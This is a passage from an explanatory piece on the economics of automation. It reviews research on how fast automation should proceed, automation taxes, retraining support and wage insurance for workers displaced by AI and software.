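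Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, study how limited borrowing affects the best speed of automation. Firms pay for automation now in return for savings later. Displaced workers lose income in the first years and recover later if they find other work. Because they can't borrow freely to spread the loss over their careers, a dollar lost early hurts them more than it otherwise would. Firms ignore this when deciding how much to automate.

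The result is more automation than is efficient, even if the government doesn't care about inequality. In the 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that slowing automation raises welfare by 4%, and find important gains even with generous social insurance. Loans or income support for people in training would address the borrowing problem more directly and leave less reason to slow automation.

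### Why gradual automation may help

Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask a similar question in *Optimal Gradualism* about past automation of routine jobs, such as data entry. In their model, displaced workers keep working but can earn no more than a machine would cost for the same work. If software can do an hour of bookkeeping for $30, a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour. Each year, some bookkeepers move to other occupations, where pay is higher.

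Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in disrupted routine jobs move to other work each year. At that rate, half would still be in those jobs after 25 years. In the example above, where a third of the displaced workers moved each year, most had moved within two years. They infer this rate from how slowly routine workers' pay recovered, so it would be too low if workers moved but still earned less, for instance because their old skills were useless. The rate is also far below the share of Americans who change occupation each year, presumably because many of those moves are to similar jobs.

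For routine workers, this slow movement led to an income loss of about 12% between 1985 and 2000, which the model projects to disappear by 2025. Over a lifetime, the harm is equivalent to a loss of 1% to 3%. This harm is modest partly because the losses came gradually, so AI that took over office work within a few years could do much more damage.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that taxing automation at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and then phasing out the tax would have removed these losses. A 10% tax makes the $30 software cost $33, so the bookkeeper can earn $33 too. The tax should be highest at first, when most displaced workers are still in their old jobs. If it lasts too long, it gives them less reason to leave those jobs.

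Lehr and Restrepo find no overall benefit in this case from slowing technological progress, which makes automation more expensive for every firm without raising revenue. A small tax on automation, by contrast, brings in money that the government can give back to households, and the firms that gain most from automation still automate.

Displaced workers in this model don't lower anyone else's pay. When a bookkeeper becomes a carer, firms buy more bookkeeping software at the same price to match the larger supply of care, and the extra output raises demand for care enough to keep carers' pay unchanged. Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, which held the amount of AI fixed, produced the opposite result. If companies can buy as much computing power as they want at a steady price, crowding should be weaker than in models where AI or other equipment is scarce. But carers may also need buildings,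 vehicles and patients who can pay, and these don't necessarily increase when software does.

The case for a tax is therefore that it would protect displaced workers. A tax could also help carers and drivers by slowing the entry of new workers into their occupations, though the model doesn't include that benefit. It would also reduce their gains from cheaper services.

### Retraining, wage insurance and who would benefit

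Making it easier to change occupation helps displaced workers almost by definition, but its effect on incumbents depends on which occupations become easier to enter. Suppose ten of the 40 non-knowledge workers in the example are drivers and couriers, and the other 30 work in occupations that need training. Two displaced workers move in the first year. If both become drivers, drivers' pay falls by 6%. If training lets one of them become an electrician or a nurse instead, drivers' pay falls by 3% and pay in the trained occupations falls by 1%.

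Making skilled trades easier to enter would therefore help drivers but hurt electricians. Many people would think this fair because electricians tend to earn more, though an electrician who spent four years as an apprentice might disagree. Making driving jobs easier to enter would change little, because they are already easy to enter.

Other office workers also gain when displaced colleagues can leave office work. An analyst who can't change occupation will compete for the remaining analyst jobs, which lowers pay in those jobs or makes them harder to get. In the example, the 54 people who kept their office jobs were unaffected only because the six who lost theirs did not compete with them.

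Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. If it covered half the gap, an office worker who went from earning $80,000 a year to $40,000 as a carer would receive an extra $20,000 a year. Wage insurance would make low-paid work more acceptable, which would shorten unemployment but could also bring more people into care work. An insured carer also has less reason to resist a pay cut. If her employer lowers her pay by $2,000, she loses only $1,000, while an uninsured carer would lose the full amount.

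Income support during training has the opposite effect on easily entered jobs, because it lets people wait for a better job. It suits younger workers best, while wage insurance makes more sense for a 60-year-old, who may otherwise stop working.

Either programme needs rules for who qualifies. The US scheme Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and wage insurance to people who had newly lost jobs because of trade, until its authorisation lapsed in July 2022. Lehr and Restrepo describe certifying these workers as costly and subjective. They cite an estimate that payments from the scheme rose by less than a cent for every dollar of pay that workers lost because of trade. Showing that AI is the reason someone has no job would probably be at least as hard, especially for a graduate whom nobody hired. Helping all displaced workers, whatever the cause, would avoid that problem but cost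 more.

Help with changing occupation can also benefit incumbents if they are eligible. A driver whose pay has fallen may want to become a nurse as much as a former manager does, and probably has less saved to live on while training. Grants limited to displaced office workers may lead them to take training places that drivers would otherwise have had. If drivers can also get grants, those who leave to train reduce the competition for fares.
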